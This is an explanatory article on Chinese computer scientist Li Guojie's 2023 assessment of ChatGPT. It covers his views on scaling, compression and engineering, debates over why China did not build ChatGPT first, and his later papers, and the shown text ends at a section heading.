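# Li Guojie's 2023 assessment of ChatGPT and what it means for China

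## Who is Li Guojie, and what did he say about ChatGPT in 2023?

Li Guojie (李国杰, born 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist who worked on supercomputers, founded a company to make them and directed the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing for eleven years. He is also an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the highest honours for an engineer in China. In the year after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people in China asked why no Chinese laboratory had made one first. Li had an unusual perspective on this question because he had spent decades trying to close a similar gap with the United States in supercomputers.

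The best record of Li's thinking in 2023 is a long essay that he appears to have submitted to a journal that October and that was published in January 2024. It is about how scientists do research and cites ChatGPT as evidence. No 2023 essay, interview or talk by him devoted solely to ChatGPT has turned up, though one may well exist.

### Career

Li graduated from Peking University in 1968, then worked in a transistor factory in Guizhou province and, from 1973, in a computer factory in Shaoyang, Hunan, according to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Li Guojie* (2022). He resumed his studies in 1978, received a master's degree in 1981 and left for Purdue University in the United States. He earned his doctorate there under the computer scientist Benjamin Wah, according to Wikipedia's *Li Guojie (computer scientist)*. He then worked as a researcher at the University of Illinois before he returned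 to China in January 1987 and joined the Institute of Computing Technology.

In 1990 he became director of a new national centre for "intelligent computers", now called the High-Performance Computer Research Center. Li made his reputation with the Dawning (曙光, Shuguang) line of supercomputers. In 1995 he founded Shuguang Information Industry, the company behind the Dawning machines, and chaired its board. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a member that year. He won the State Science and Technology Progress Award four times between 1995 and 2004, including one first-class award.

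He ran the Institute of Computing Technology from December 1999 to January 2011, and in 2004 he became president of the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computer scientists. He has since become the federation's honorary president and the institute's chief scientist.

Li knows from practice what large amounts of computing power can and cannot do, so his opinion on that subject deserves attention. But his main fields are computer architecture, parallel algorithms and technology strategy, with artificial intelligence (AI) among his other interests, and he had not trained a chatbot of ChatGPT's size. He is also attached to his own institute, and the three examples he chose of AI succeeding in research all have ties to it.

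### What ChatGPT was

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, and anyone who opened an account could type a question and get an answer in fluent prose. Mackenzie (2023), in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, calls the company small but lavishly funded. Zhao and Liu (赵 and 刘, 2023) recalled in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪*, a review of the year for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that OpenAI held no launch event.

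ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This training enables it to answer questions and write. A neural network is a mesh of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each unit acts on the others. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

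OpenAI withheld many technical details, but the philosopher Xu (徐), of Fudan University in Shanghai, explained the known stages of ChatGPT's training to Chinese readers. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After repeating this over an enormous body of text, the network can continue almost any passage. It does not yet reliably answer questions, because a question on a web page may be followed by an answer, another question or an advertisement.

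The later stages of training turn this text-continuing network into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample questions and the network trains on them. People then compare several of the model's own answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those ratings to score answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ratings reflect what people prefer to read, which is not always what is true, so fluent mistakes can score well, and ChatGPT made many of them.

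Zhang, Yang and Xu (张, 杨 and 徐, 2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* (The current state and future directions of ChatGPT and generative AI), identified three key techniques. Two are the pre-training and the learning from human ratings described above. The third is in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the message and the model learns the task from them without any change to its parameters. All three researchers worked at the Institute of Automation, which, like Li's institute, is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They submitted their survey at the end of June 2023, by which time Chinese specialists understood the general method.

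### The rush to build rivals

ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. *浅析ChatGPT* (2023) (A brief analysis of ChatGPT), a survey in a Chinese imaging journal, described this as the fastest growth of any consumer application. On 26 February, whb.cn (2023), the site of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, wrote that Chinese technology companies looked somewhat unprepared. None had released a similar product, but Baidu, Alibaba, JD.com, Huawei and NetEase had all confirmed that they were working on one.

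Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, promised to release a public chatbot called Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言, Ernie Bot in English) in March and planned to build it into search. Alibaba's research arm was testing a chatbot internally, and leaked screenshots suggested a link with DingTalk, its workplace software. NetEase's education business was trying out the technology in spoken-language tutoring and essay marking. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had stepped up its project in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and aimed to put the results in a study device for pupils by May.

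In March, *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (Cheng, 2023) reported that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, was planning a company around what he called "AI 2.0" and did not want to make just a Chinese version of ChatGPT.

By the summer the press was calling this the "war of a hundred models" (百模大战). On 3 July, ahead of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Gao (郜, 2023) wrote in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* that Chinese companies, universities and research institutes had already released dozens of models. Gao also recalled that the top prize at the previous year's conference, months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, had gone to Zidong Taichu (紫东太初), a large model that the Institute of Automation and Huawei had developed to handle three kinds of data. So China already had large models before ChatGPT, though the public wasn't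 talking about them.

At the end of the year the count was above 100. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*, Che nevertheless described China as still playing catch-up, with American restrictions on advanced chips limiting the computing power its developers could use. Zhao and Liu cite a count from Beijing's municipal science authorities in which China and the United States together accounted for 80% of the general-purpose large models released worldwide. That figure reflects how many teams had joined in but not how good their models were, which was Li's concern.

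### What Li wrote

Li's expectations before ChatGPT were measured. In a November 2018 talk in Shenzhen, he argued that the revival of AI had opened an intelligent stage of the information age, not the start of a new "intelligent era", according to Tencent Cloud's notice for the talk, *中国工程院院士李国杰:理性地认识人工智能* (Understanding AI rationally). Two years later, in a review paper that grew out of a conference he had initiated, he and his co-authors wrote that research combining human brains with computers might become a mainstream way of doing science within 10 to 20 years.

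In his 2023 essay, Li returns to that second prediction. He wrote *Intelligent Scientific Research (AI4R)* (智能化科研(AI4R):第五科研范式; Li, 2024) for the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, of which he is an associate editor-in-chief. It opened a group of articles on changing research methods whose preparation he had guided. He addressed scientists in every field, most of whom do not work on AI.

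The issue is dated January 2024, but Li probably submitted the text in October 2023. Its digital identifier contains the number 20231007002, and the first eight digits look like the date 7 October 2023. *人工智能驱动的科学研究新范式* (A new paradigm of AI-driven scientific research; Wang and Miao, 2023), published in the same journal, supports that reading. Its identifier contains 20230406002, and the journal lists the manuscript as received on 7 April 2023, one day after the date in the identifier. Li could have revised his wording between submission and print.

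Li places AI in a history of research methods. Scientists first used experiment and observation, then theory. Computers made simulation possible, and the flood of data from the internet led to a fourth approach, which the American computer scientist Jim Gray described in his last lecture, in 2007. Li proposes a fifth, "AI for research" (AI4R), in which AI takes part throughout the research process, in technology and engineering as well as in science. He chose the name because he thought the more common "AI for science" left out engineers.

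Two achievements persuaded him that the fifth approach had arrived: AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and the line of language models behind ChatGPT, especially its 2023 successor, GPT-4. He thought both made correct guesses that their developers could not fully explain, and he took this as a sign of real, though nonhuman, intelligence. He attributed their success mainly to a change in how machines compute, and secondarily to raw computing power. He blamed China's lag partly on its own scientists' disbelief that machines could be intelligent at all. He warned that the hundreds of Chinese models then appearing would waste computing power if their makers only produced small imitations of large ones.

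Li thought language models might prove to be one stage in the development of AI and not the best route to general intelligence, which he put at least 20 years away. His overall view had changed less than some of his more enthusiastic passages suggest. In 2018 he had denied that an intelligent era was beginning. In 2023 he still used the phrase "intelligent stage" of the information era to describe where humanity was, but he now saw it as on its way to an intelligent era.

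### Later papers

Several later papers show how Li's view developed, but they may not reflect what he thought in 2023. The earliest is *大数据与计算模型* (Big data and computing models), which he published in the first 2024 issue of the journal Big Data. He may have written it in 2023, but its publication details don't prove that. In the abstract, he repeats the claim that AI owes its success to a changed way of computing, and predicts that synthetic (machine-generated) data will become the main source of training material. Later in 2024, in *智能时代呼唤新的科研方法* (The intelligent era calls for new research methods), he urged Chinese researchers to try for disruptive innovation in the basic models themselves.

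Li's next long statement dates from December 2024. In *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* (2025) (Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology), he called large models an unprecedented breakthrough in the history of AI. He dated the real shock to June 2020 and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, more than two years before most people had heard of ChatGPT. He had also become more doubtful about the value of making models ever larger. In the 2023 essay, he had thought it too early to judge whether larger models would keep bringing gains, as some expected, or whether the gains would level off, as others did. Fourteen months later, he wrote that the period of relying on size alone might be ending.

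In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that drew worldwide attention for its low cost. Within weeks, Li responded with a much more confident paper, *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025) (Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek). He credited DeepSeek with breaking the "superstition" that enormous computing power and spending were the only way forward, and he described Chinese companies as going from chasing others to rewriting the rules. Later that year, he returned to theory in a calmer paper, *人工智能到底是一门什么学问？* (2025) (What kind of discipline is AI?), arguing that AI has outgrown its place as a branch of computer science but still lacks the settled foundations of a mature discipline.

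## Why did ChatGPT cause such a stir, and what did Li think it showed about scale and engineering?

### Li's account of the stir

Li explained the excitement over ChatGPT most fully in his December 2024 paper on intelligent computing, with two years of hindsight. He began by noting that one model could chat fluently, write articles and translate between languages. Earlier AI programs had sometimes impressed people, but each worked in a narrow field and none came into general use.

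Li also wrote that machines had passed the Turing test in some fields, and so had reached a goal that AI researchers had pursued for decades. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a human.

ChatGPT also caused a stir because nobody could say why the "black box" was so powerful. Li compared this with the two "clouds" that hung over physics around 1900, unsolved puzzles that led to relativity and quantum mechanics. He hoped that the unexplained success of large models might likewise lead to a new scientific theory. Finally, people were now using AI outside the laboratory. By August 2024, Chinese companies had registered more than 190 generative models for public use, with over 600 million registered users.

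Li's chronology credits GPT-3 with a record that belonged to ChatGPT. He said the model gained 200 million users in under two years, a record for any internet product, but GPT-3 was mainly a service for software developers.

Outside estimates put ChatGPT at about 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. The public paid little attention to a model of that size in 2020 but a great deal in late 2022, so size can't explain the timing. The more likely causes are the later stages of training and a free web page where anyone could try the result. Li gives a better explanation of why the technology impressed specialists than of why the public noticed it when they did.

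Li saw very little new science in the achievement. At the end of the same paper, he called machine learning from data a great success in engineering only. He wrote that the basic theory of AI had seen no fundamental breakthrough and was still in the age of Galileo.

Li did credit an old scientific idea, the mathematical model of a neural network that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In his 2025 paper on AI as a discipline, he dated the field from their work. Most histories start with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, but Li pointed out that the workshop produced no landmark paper.

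For most of the time since, researchers who wrote explicit rules and symbols into their programs dominated the field. Li credited Geoffrey Hinton and others for persisting with neural networks until one such network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In his account, data, computing power and money came next. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He thought most of that went on electricity, which is doubtful because the chips normally cost far more than the power to run them.

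### Scale in numbers

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had about 0.12 billion parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, nearly 1,500 times as many as the first model. All three used the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes the words of a passage in parallel, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. OpenAI added layers (12, then 48, then 96) and trained the models on more text, but changed the basic design little.

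The company had evidence that this would pay. In January 2020 its researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they trained many models of different sizes and measured the "loss" of each. Loss is a measure of prediction error. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. They found that loss followed a simple power law:

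L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant fitted to the results. The formula holds if the model is trained on enough text for long enough.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a drop of about 16%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 16% again. Going from the size of GPT-1 to the size of GPT-3 should cut the loss by about 42%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

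A 16% cut in loss is a bigger improvement than it may sound. If the loss starts at 2.0, on the natural-logarithm scale that researchers use, the cut brings it down to 1.68. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text then rises from 13.5% to 18.6%, and the gain applies to every piece of every sentence. The improvement was also predictable, so a company could train small models cheaply, extend the trend line and decide whether a large model was worth the money.

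The next problem was to carry out the training. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is a word or piece of a word). About two of the six go on making the prediction and four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the total is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations.

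A chip that kept up 100 trillion operations a second would need about a hundred years. A thousand such chips would need about five weeks, if none failed or had to wait for the others.

It makes sense to call ChatGPT an engineering achievement, because the chips that train a large model have to constantly exchange their adjustments to it. Li noted that delays usually have to stay within a few milliseconds or less, so companies trained large models on machines packed into one site, no more than a kilometre or two across.

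These figures are now dated. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that models of GPT-3's generation were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text could perform better with the same computing power. Developers changed their training methods accordingly.

### "Big data and computing models"

Despite those numbers, Li ranked a new "computing model", his term for the basic way in which a machine computes, above computing power. In "Big data and computing models", he responded to the popular Chinese slogan 大力出奇迹, roughly "brute force works miracles", by denying that AI's success was in essence a miracle of large computing power.

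He presented the history of computing as a contest between two such models, the Turing machine and the neural network. The Turing machine is Turing's 1936 description of computation as a fixed procedure that works through its input step by step. At the end of 2024, Li said that a strict Turing computation must have all its input before it starts and that its power to solve problems never changes, while a learning system keeps taking in new data and improves as it does. He granted that every step inside the computer is still ordinary Turing computation, but held that the learning process as a whole is not.

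A theorist would object to that last part. A training run is a program that turns a large body of data into a set of parameters, and a Turing machine could do the same thing, very slowly. So neural networks on digital computers can't compute anything that was uncomputable before. Li's claim is easier to defend if it is about where programs come from. Programmers used to write the rules, and now a training procedure finds them in data, which is a big change but doesn't require a new theory of computation.

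Li named emergence as the hallmark of large models, meaning that they have abilities which smaller models of the same kind lack. In the later paper he wrote that "miracles" begin at hundreds of billions of parameters. Gradual improvement can produce what looks like a sudden threshold, so emergence can be consistent with the smooth curve of the scaling law. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. Anyone who looks only at finished tasks sees a new ability appear, even though the underlying skill has improved gradually. Emergence may therefore be real for the user without a sudden change in how the model learns. The threshold also depends on the task and the training, and later models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters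 did things that GPT-3 could not.

He then argued that the essence of large models is compression. This is right in an exact sense, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space by giving short codes to likely words. A word with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. The average number of bits per word is the loss in the scaling law, expressed in different units. When ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16%, the compressed text gets 16% shorter.

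Li Guojie took the idea further with the help of Li Ming, an authority on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Li Ming thought a compressor that reached this limit would probably amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities. No program can find the shortest length in every case, so the limit is an ideal to approach.

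Li also made a rougher argument, that models compress petabytes of data into terabytes or gigabytes of parameters, a reduction of more than a thousand times. For GPT-3, the reduction is only between three and four times, since its 300 billion training tokens come to a little over a terabyte of text and its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Small models trained on far more text come much closer to Li's figure.

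Compression also helps to explain hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, which Li discussed in the same paper. The usual explanation is that a model can't retain everything in its training data. It retains facts that appear thousands of times but may lose a detail that appeared only once or twice, such as the birthplace of a minor official. When a user asks for a lost detail, the model makes up a typical answer, which reads as smoothly as a true one. Compression isn't the only cause, because human raters who prefer a definite answer to an honest "I'm not sure" also teach the model to guess.

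The evidence on scaling partly supports Li's main claim. He is right that computing power alone did nothing, in the sense that a chatbot made of hand-written rules would not have gained any rules if it had been given GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations. But neural networks had been around for decades, and Li himself attributed their poor results to having too few parameters, so the new computing model also needed scale.

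He came close to saying so in *智能时代呼唤新的科研方法*, also from 2024. There he claimed only that the breakthrough did not rely *mainly* on large computing power, and he suggested that neural networks might be nearing the level of complexity at which they can handle hard problems. Such a threshold is a matter of scale. His position is consistent if he means that neural networks were the right way to compute but that this became clear only once they were very large. But then he can't treat computing power as secondary, because it was one of the hardest things to get for a laboratory that already knew about neural networks and wanted to match GPT-3.

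### Had scaling hit a ceiling?

By December 2024 several well-known researchers doubted that larger models would keep bringing large gains. Li cited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had said that useful new training data was nearly used up. He also cited Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard text for believers in computing power, and who now saw no route to AGI through language models. Li was more cautious and thought models might keep growing for some years. He compared this to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which companies had kept finding ways to extend despite years of announcements that it was over.

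In his February 2025 paper on DeepSeek, he argued this more strongly. He wrote that the scaling law generalises from a few years of experience at OpenAI and other companies and is not a law of nature like Newton's, so it is a conjecture to a scientist and a bet to an investor. The bet is expensive because steady gains in performance require inputs that keep multiplying. By his figures, GPT-4 had about ten times the parameters of GPT-3 and took almost 24 times as many chips and almost 70 times as much computation. These are estimates, as OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. Li expected large models to level off, as the speeds of airliners and the clock speeds of computer chips did.

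Li's argument about cost is sound, because under the 2020 formula each further 16% reduction in loss requires ten times as many parameters. His evidence that the ceiling might already be near was much weaker. OpenAI had still not released GPT-5, and Li suggested this might mean scaling no longer had much effect, but a company can delay a product for many reasons. He also said there were no grounds for calling scaling finished, since the human brain still had at least a hundred times as many connections as the largest artificial networks.

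OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months later, and progress since then has been very fast. Mathematics is a good measure of it because Li used it himself. In December 2024 he cited a prediction, which he attributed to the mathematician Terence Tao, that AI would match or overtake the best human mathematicians within ten years. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. GPT-5's delay did not mean that AI in general was about to stall.

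It is harder to say what this means for scaling, because model size was only one of the things that changed. Reinforcement learning now rewarded correct solutions as well as answers that people liked, and it became a major source of gains in reasoning. Li admired DeepSeek's R1 model for getting a base model to reason by this method alone, without human-written examples. That describes an experimental version called R1-Zero; the released R1 did use some examples. Developers also let models work longer on each question and chose or generated better training data. In 2024 Li had already reported the computer scientist Andrew Ng's advice to move from "big data" to "good data", including Ng's claim that 50 well-designed examples could be enough for a task such as spotting defects in a factory.

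Even the size of a model has become harder to define. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is divided into many specialist parts and uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The 2020 formula was fitted to models that used every parameter for every token, so it's unclear which number to put into it.

Li Guojie was struck by s1, a model that a team under the Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li had trained in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips for less than $50. He said it outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. But the team started with a finished Alibaba model and trained it on answers from a Google model, and the $50 doesn't include the cost of producing the Alibaba model or the answers.

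A clean test of model size would change only the size and keep the data, the training method and the time per question fixed. The leading companies publish few such comparisons for their best models. They have also kept buying enormous amounts of computing power, much of it for reinforcement learning and for running the models, so the progress since 2025 doesn't show that efficiency has replaced scale either. That progress fits Li's milder forecast, that increasing size *alone* would stop being the main way to improve models, better than the claim that scaling would stop producing gains.

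By the summer of 2026, Li's doubts had shifted from the size of AI models to their design. That July, *李国杰院士拆解AI赛道三大核心命题* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, described his view that the Transformer alone was unlikely to produce true AGI.

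## Why did Li think Chinese research had not produced it first, and how was his view received?

In his 2023 essay, Li said that China had fallen behind partly because many of its scientists did not believe a machine could be intelligent. No text from 2023 has turned up in which he goes through the other likely causes one by one, such as how China assesses and funds its researchers or how its universities work with companies. Other people, including a colleague at Li's institute, did blame some of those things in early 2023.

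### Disbelief in machine intelligence

Disbelief could seriously hold back research because OpenAI had to spend a lot of money before it had much to show. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and a research director who saw GPT-2 as a clever autocomplete had no reason to pay for a model that large. The 2020 work on scaling wouldn't necessarily have persuaded them, because people disagreed about whether smaller errors in guessing the next word would ever lead to something like intelligence.

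In May 2023, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Global Times that he would most like to ask the ChatGPT team why they kept going when the market responded badly to GPT-1 and GPT-2. He also wanted to know how they had got from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with only 100,000 training questions, when many companies had used millions and got poor results. He suspected that this was OpenAI's core secret. But OpenAI had described the method, with numbers of about that size, in an early 2022 paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. Chinese teams could have read it months before ChatGPT came out.

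Li's later writing suggests why scientists in particular might have held back. In *The intelligent era calls for new research methods*, he urged them to give up absolute certainty and tolerate "black box" models for a time. A scientist who insisted on an explanation first would have avoided large language models.

However, some leading Chinese scientists believed in machine intelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which Huang Tiejun, of Peking University, saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain. Huang later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory among the first in China to develop large language models. The second version of its Wudao (悟道) model, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only some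 of them for each token.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, fits Li's description better. In 2022 he was still calling machines' intelligence rudimentary. He wanted a "third generation" of AI that would combine neural networks with explicit knowledge. This was a reasonable research programme, but it gave nobody a reason to make the existing networks a hundred times larger. Li himself was still cautious in 2018, the year of the first GPT.

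Li was probably right that many senior people had doubts. But the Wudao team had enough belief and money to train an enormous model, and it still didn't make ChatGPT. It seems to have fallen short later, in turning a model that continues text into an assistant and releasing it to the public. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of iFlytek, saw a similar weakness across the country. According to the South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*, he thought Chinese institutions and companies had released a number of large language models but still had to work out general-purpose pre-training and reinforcement learning from human ratings.

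### Computing power and data

Li ranked computing power below the change in how machines compute, so he could not treat a shortage of chips as the main reason for China's lag. The dates support him. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022, and during that training Chinese companies could legally buy the same kinds of chips if they were willing to pay for enough of them. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China at the end of August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and widened the restrictions that October.

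The restrictions became important later, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up. By December 2024, Li listed how to overcome the computing shortage among the questions everyone was asking. But Guo Yike, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Global Times in 2024 that China probably had the second-largest computing power in the world and should stop blaming everything on a lack of it. He thought the main problem was innovation in basic science. He also cited a count of more than 38,000 Chinese patent applications in generative AI between 2014 and 2023, six times the American number, though if he is right about the main problem, patent counts are a poor guide to who will make the next breakthrough.

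A lack of Chinese text doesn't explain much either. Chinese made up only about 0.1% of the words in GPT-3's training data, yet ChatGPT could hold a conversation in Chinese. A Chinese laboratory could also have trained on English text. The data that people had long considered one of China's advantages in AI was mostly records of what people bought, watched and clicked on, which are of little use for teaching a model to write.

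### Money, research and people

Bao Yungang, a researcher at Li's institute, gave a broader explanation on the microblogging site Weibo. Jiang reported in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision* (South China Morning Post, April 2023) that Bao cited visionary leaders, first-rate teams and large funding. Bao also gave much of the credit to a 2019 change in OpenAI's legal form.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which could accept donations but couldn't offer investors a return. In 2019 it set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The cap was so high that investors gave up very little, so the change probably mattered mostly because it let OpenAI raise commercial money.

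Zhang Hui and colleagues reached a similar view in *ChatGPT:从技术创新到范式革命* (ChatGPT: from technological innovation to paradigm revolution), which they submitted to a Chinese science-policy journal in February 2023. They attributed ChatGPT to OpenAI's mission, its flat, project-based organisation and its capped-return financing. They thought OpenAI had also made good use of open-source and crowdsourced work. They considered ChatGPT only an incremental step from OpenAI's earlier products, but a breakthrough compared with what its competitors had.

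Bao pointed out that one could also ask why Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hadn't made ChatGPT. The question is a good test of every explanation for China's lag, because a cause that was also present in America can't be the whole reason. Lack of money can explain why universities in both countries didn't build it, since few research grants in either would cover the cost of training a model like GPT-3.

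Google had far more money than OpenAI, so funding doesn't explain why Google didn't release a chatbot like ChatGPT first. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and in 2021 it announced a chatbot called LaMDA. It kept LaMDA largely to itself because managers worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI was a small company with no search engine to protect. Bao's point about leadership can account for this difference, but it's hard to test because people tend to call leaders visionary after they have succeeded.

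Jiang quotes Liang Zheng, who studies technology policy at Tsinghua University, as saying that no Chinese company was investing heavily in basic research and that nobody was taking "the step from 0 to 1". Sun Maosong, also of Tsinghua, made a similar argument that summer. *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (Jin, 2023) reports his view that six months of trying to catch up had narrowed the gap somewhat but brought no qualitative change. The investor Xia Zuoquan, an early backer of the carmaker BYD, gave another reason, the lack of a mature capital market, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post.

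This explanation is hard to reconcile with Li's view that ChatGPT contained very little new science. Any Chinese company could use the Transformer without having done the research behind it. Google did that research and still didn't produce ChatGPT, so basic research isn't enough. Liang has a stronger case if the "step from 0 to 1" means trying something before anyone has shown that it works. A company that does its own long-term research employs people who can recognise a promising idea early, and they might have argued for a Chinese GPT-3 in 2019.

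Zhang Zhihua (2023), a machine-learning researcher at Peking University, thought China had too few people who excelled at both algorithms and engineering. This fits Li's view of ChatGPT as an engineering achievement. In April 2023 Zhang wrote that students can teach themselves algorithms but can't gain engineering experience alone. Many Chinese programmers had learned from open-source projects, but work on general AI needs too much computing power and data for hobbyists to practise it.

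Zhang also blamed the universities for dividing resources in a way that separated computer science from statistics, the two disciplines AI depends on most. Computer scientists preferred fields with quick results to theory and systems, which are hard and slow. Doctoral students worked to meet project targets or publish papers, and Zhang wanted them to work on important problems instead. American doctoral students also need papers, but the difference may be that many of them then went to Google or OpenAI, where they could practise on very large computers.

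### Censorship and the state

Yuan (2023), in *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, a column for The New York Times, put much of the blame on the government. Yuan recalled that years earlier China had seemed ready to challenge American dominance in AI, with plenty of data, eager entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and supportive policies. Yuan thought that tighter censorship, more state intervention and entrepreneurs' reluctance to invest for the long term had since held the technology industry back.

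Censorship was one cause in China that didn't apply to Google or Stanford. Chatbots are particularly hard to censor because they write a new answer each time, so nobody can approve their words in advance. In February 2023, a small Chinese company had to suspend its chatbot, ChatYuan, within days of releasing an updated version. Users had posted its answers, which included a gloomy view of the Chinese economy and a description of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a war of aggression. Large companies had more to lose from a similar suspension and would have noticed what happened to ChatYuan.

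State intervention also came at a bad time, just when a Chinese company would have had to commit to a very large language model to have it ready by 2022. The government began its campaign against China's big internet companies in late 2020, a few months after GPT-3 was released, and in April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position.

But censorship better explains why a company would hesitate to release a chatbot than why it would fail to build one. A company could have trained an excellent model and kept it in the laboratory, as Google did with LaMDA. Chinese companies also had an advantage at home because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*).

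The launches of March 2023 help to separate China's failure to be first from its delay in getting a chatbot to the public. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after OpenAI moved ahead again with GPT-4 and five days before Google let the public try Bard, which got a cool response. Baidu was therefore no later than Google with a first answer to ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to most of the world in May, but Baidu limited access until 31 August, when it received government approval under new rules for generative AI. Google had also failed to be first, but the delay in reaching the public was partly due to China's own rules.

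### The response to Li

Hardly any public response to Li's explanation has turned up. No named commentator appears to have disputed what he said about disbelief, and no technology site appears to have run the essay under its own headline. This isn't very surprising, since Li published it in a journal for scientists and research administrators more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT was only one of his examples.

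By then the Chinese press had been arguing about the gap for almost a year. On 10 February 2023, Zhao (2023), who runs the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, warned Chinese companies in *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field* not to be complacent or dwell on past achievements, because only the next innovation counts. The debate continued in 2024, when China Daily asked Liu Dongmei, of a state institute for science policy, why neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's video generator Sora had come from China. Liu agreed that American companies had taken the lead in the underlying models, but said that China had started late and was catching up strongly.

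A lack of public criticism doesn't show that people agreed with Li. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid saying things that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. The same limits applied to Li. In a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he could safely criticise scientists for their disbelief, but he would have been unlikely to blame censorship even if he thought it mattered.

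### Risk-taking in 2026

Few people in Chinese AI now doubt that large models are worth building, so the disbelief Li complained about no longer explains much. But a related complaint persists. At the AGI-Next forum in Beijing in January 2026, leading figures from Chinese AI companies discussed whether one of those companies could overtake the Americans. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese internet company Tencent, said China had too few people willing to take risks on new paradigms, meaning basic approaches that nobody has yet shown to work.

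Yao thought Chinese teams were very good at working out a method once someone else had proved it possible, as they had with pre-training. It was much harder to get people to work on long-term memory, or on models that keep learning after training, because nobody knew whether those efforts would succeed. This is close to what had puzzled Zhou Hongyi about OpenAI in 2023.

Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, returned to the subject of computing power. He said American companies could devote a great deal of it to research on the next generation of models, while his own team needed most of what it had to serve customers. If so, caution is partly a result of scarcity, because a laboratory with few spare chips can't run many experiments that might fail. Li's 2023 explanation doesn't adequately account for scientists who believe in an idea but lack the computing power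 to try it.

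## What did Li want Chinese science and industry to do, and how has that advice held up?

Li addressed most of the advice in his 2023 essay to working scientists, because he thought they were the main obstacle to using AI in research. He wrote that many still regarded AI as outside their subject and interdisciplinary work as unorthodox. His advice to industry was shorter, and he added to it in 2024 and 2025.

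### Advice to scientists

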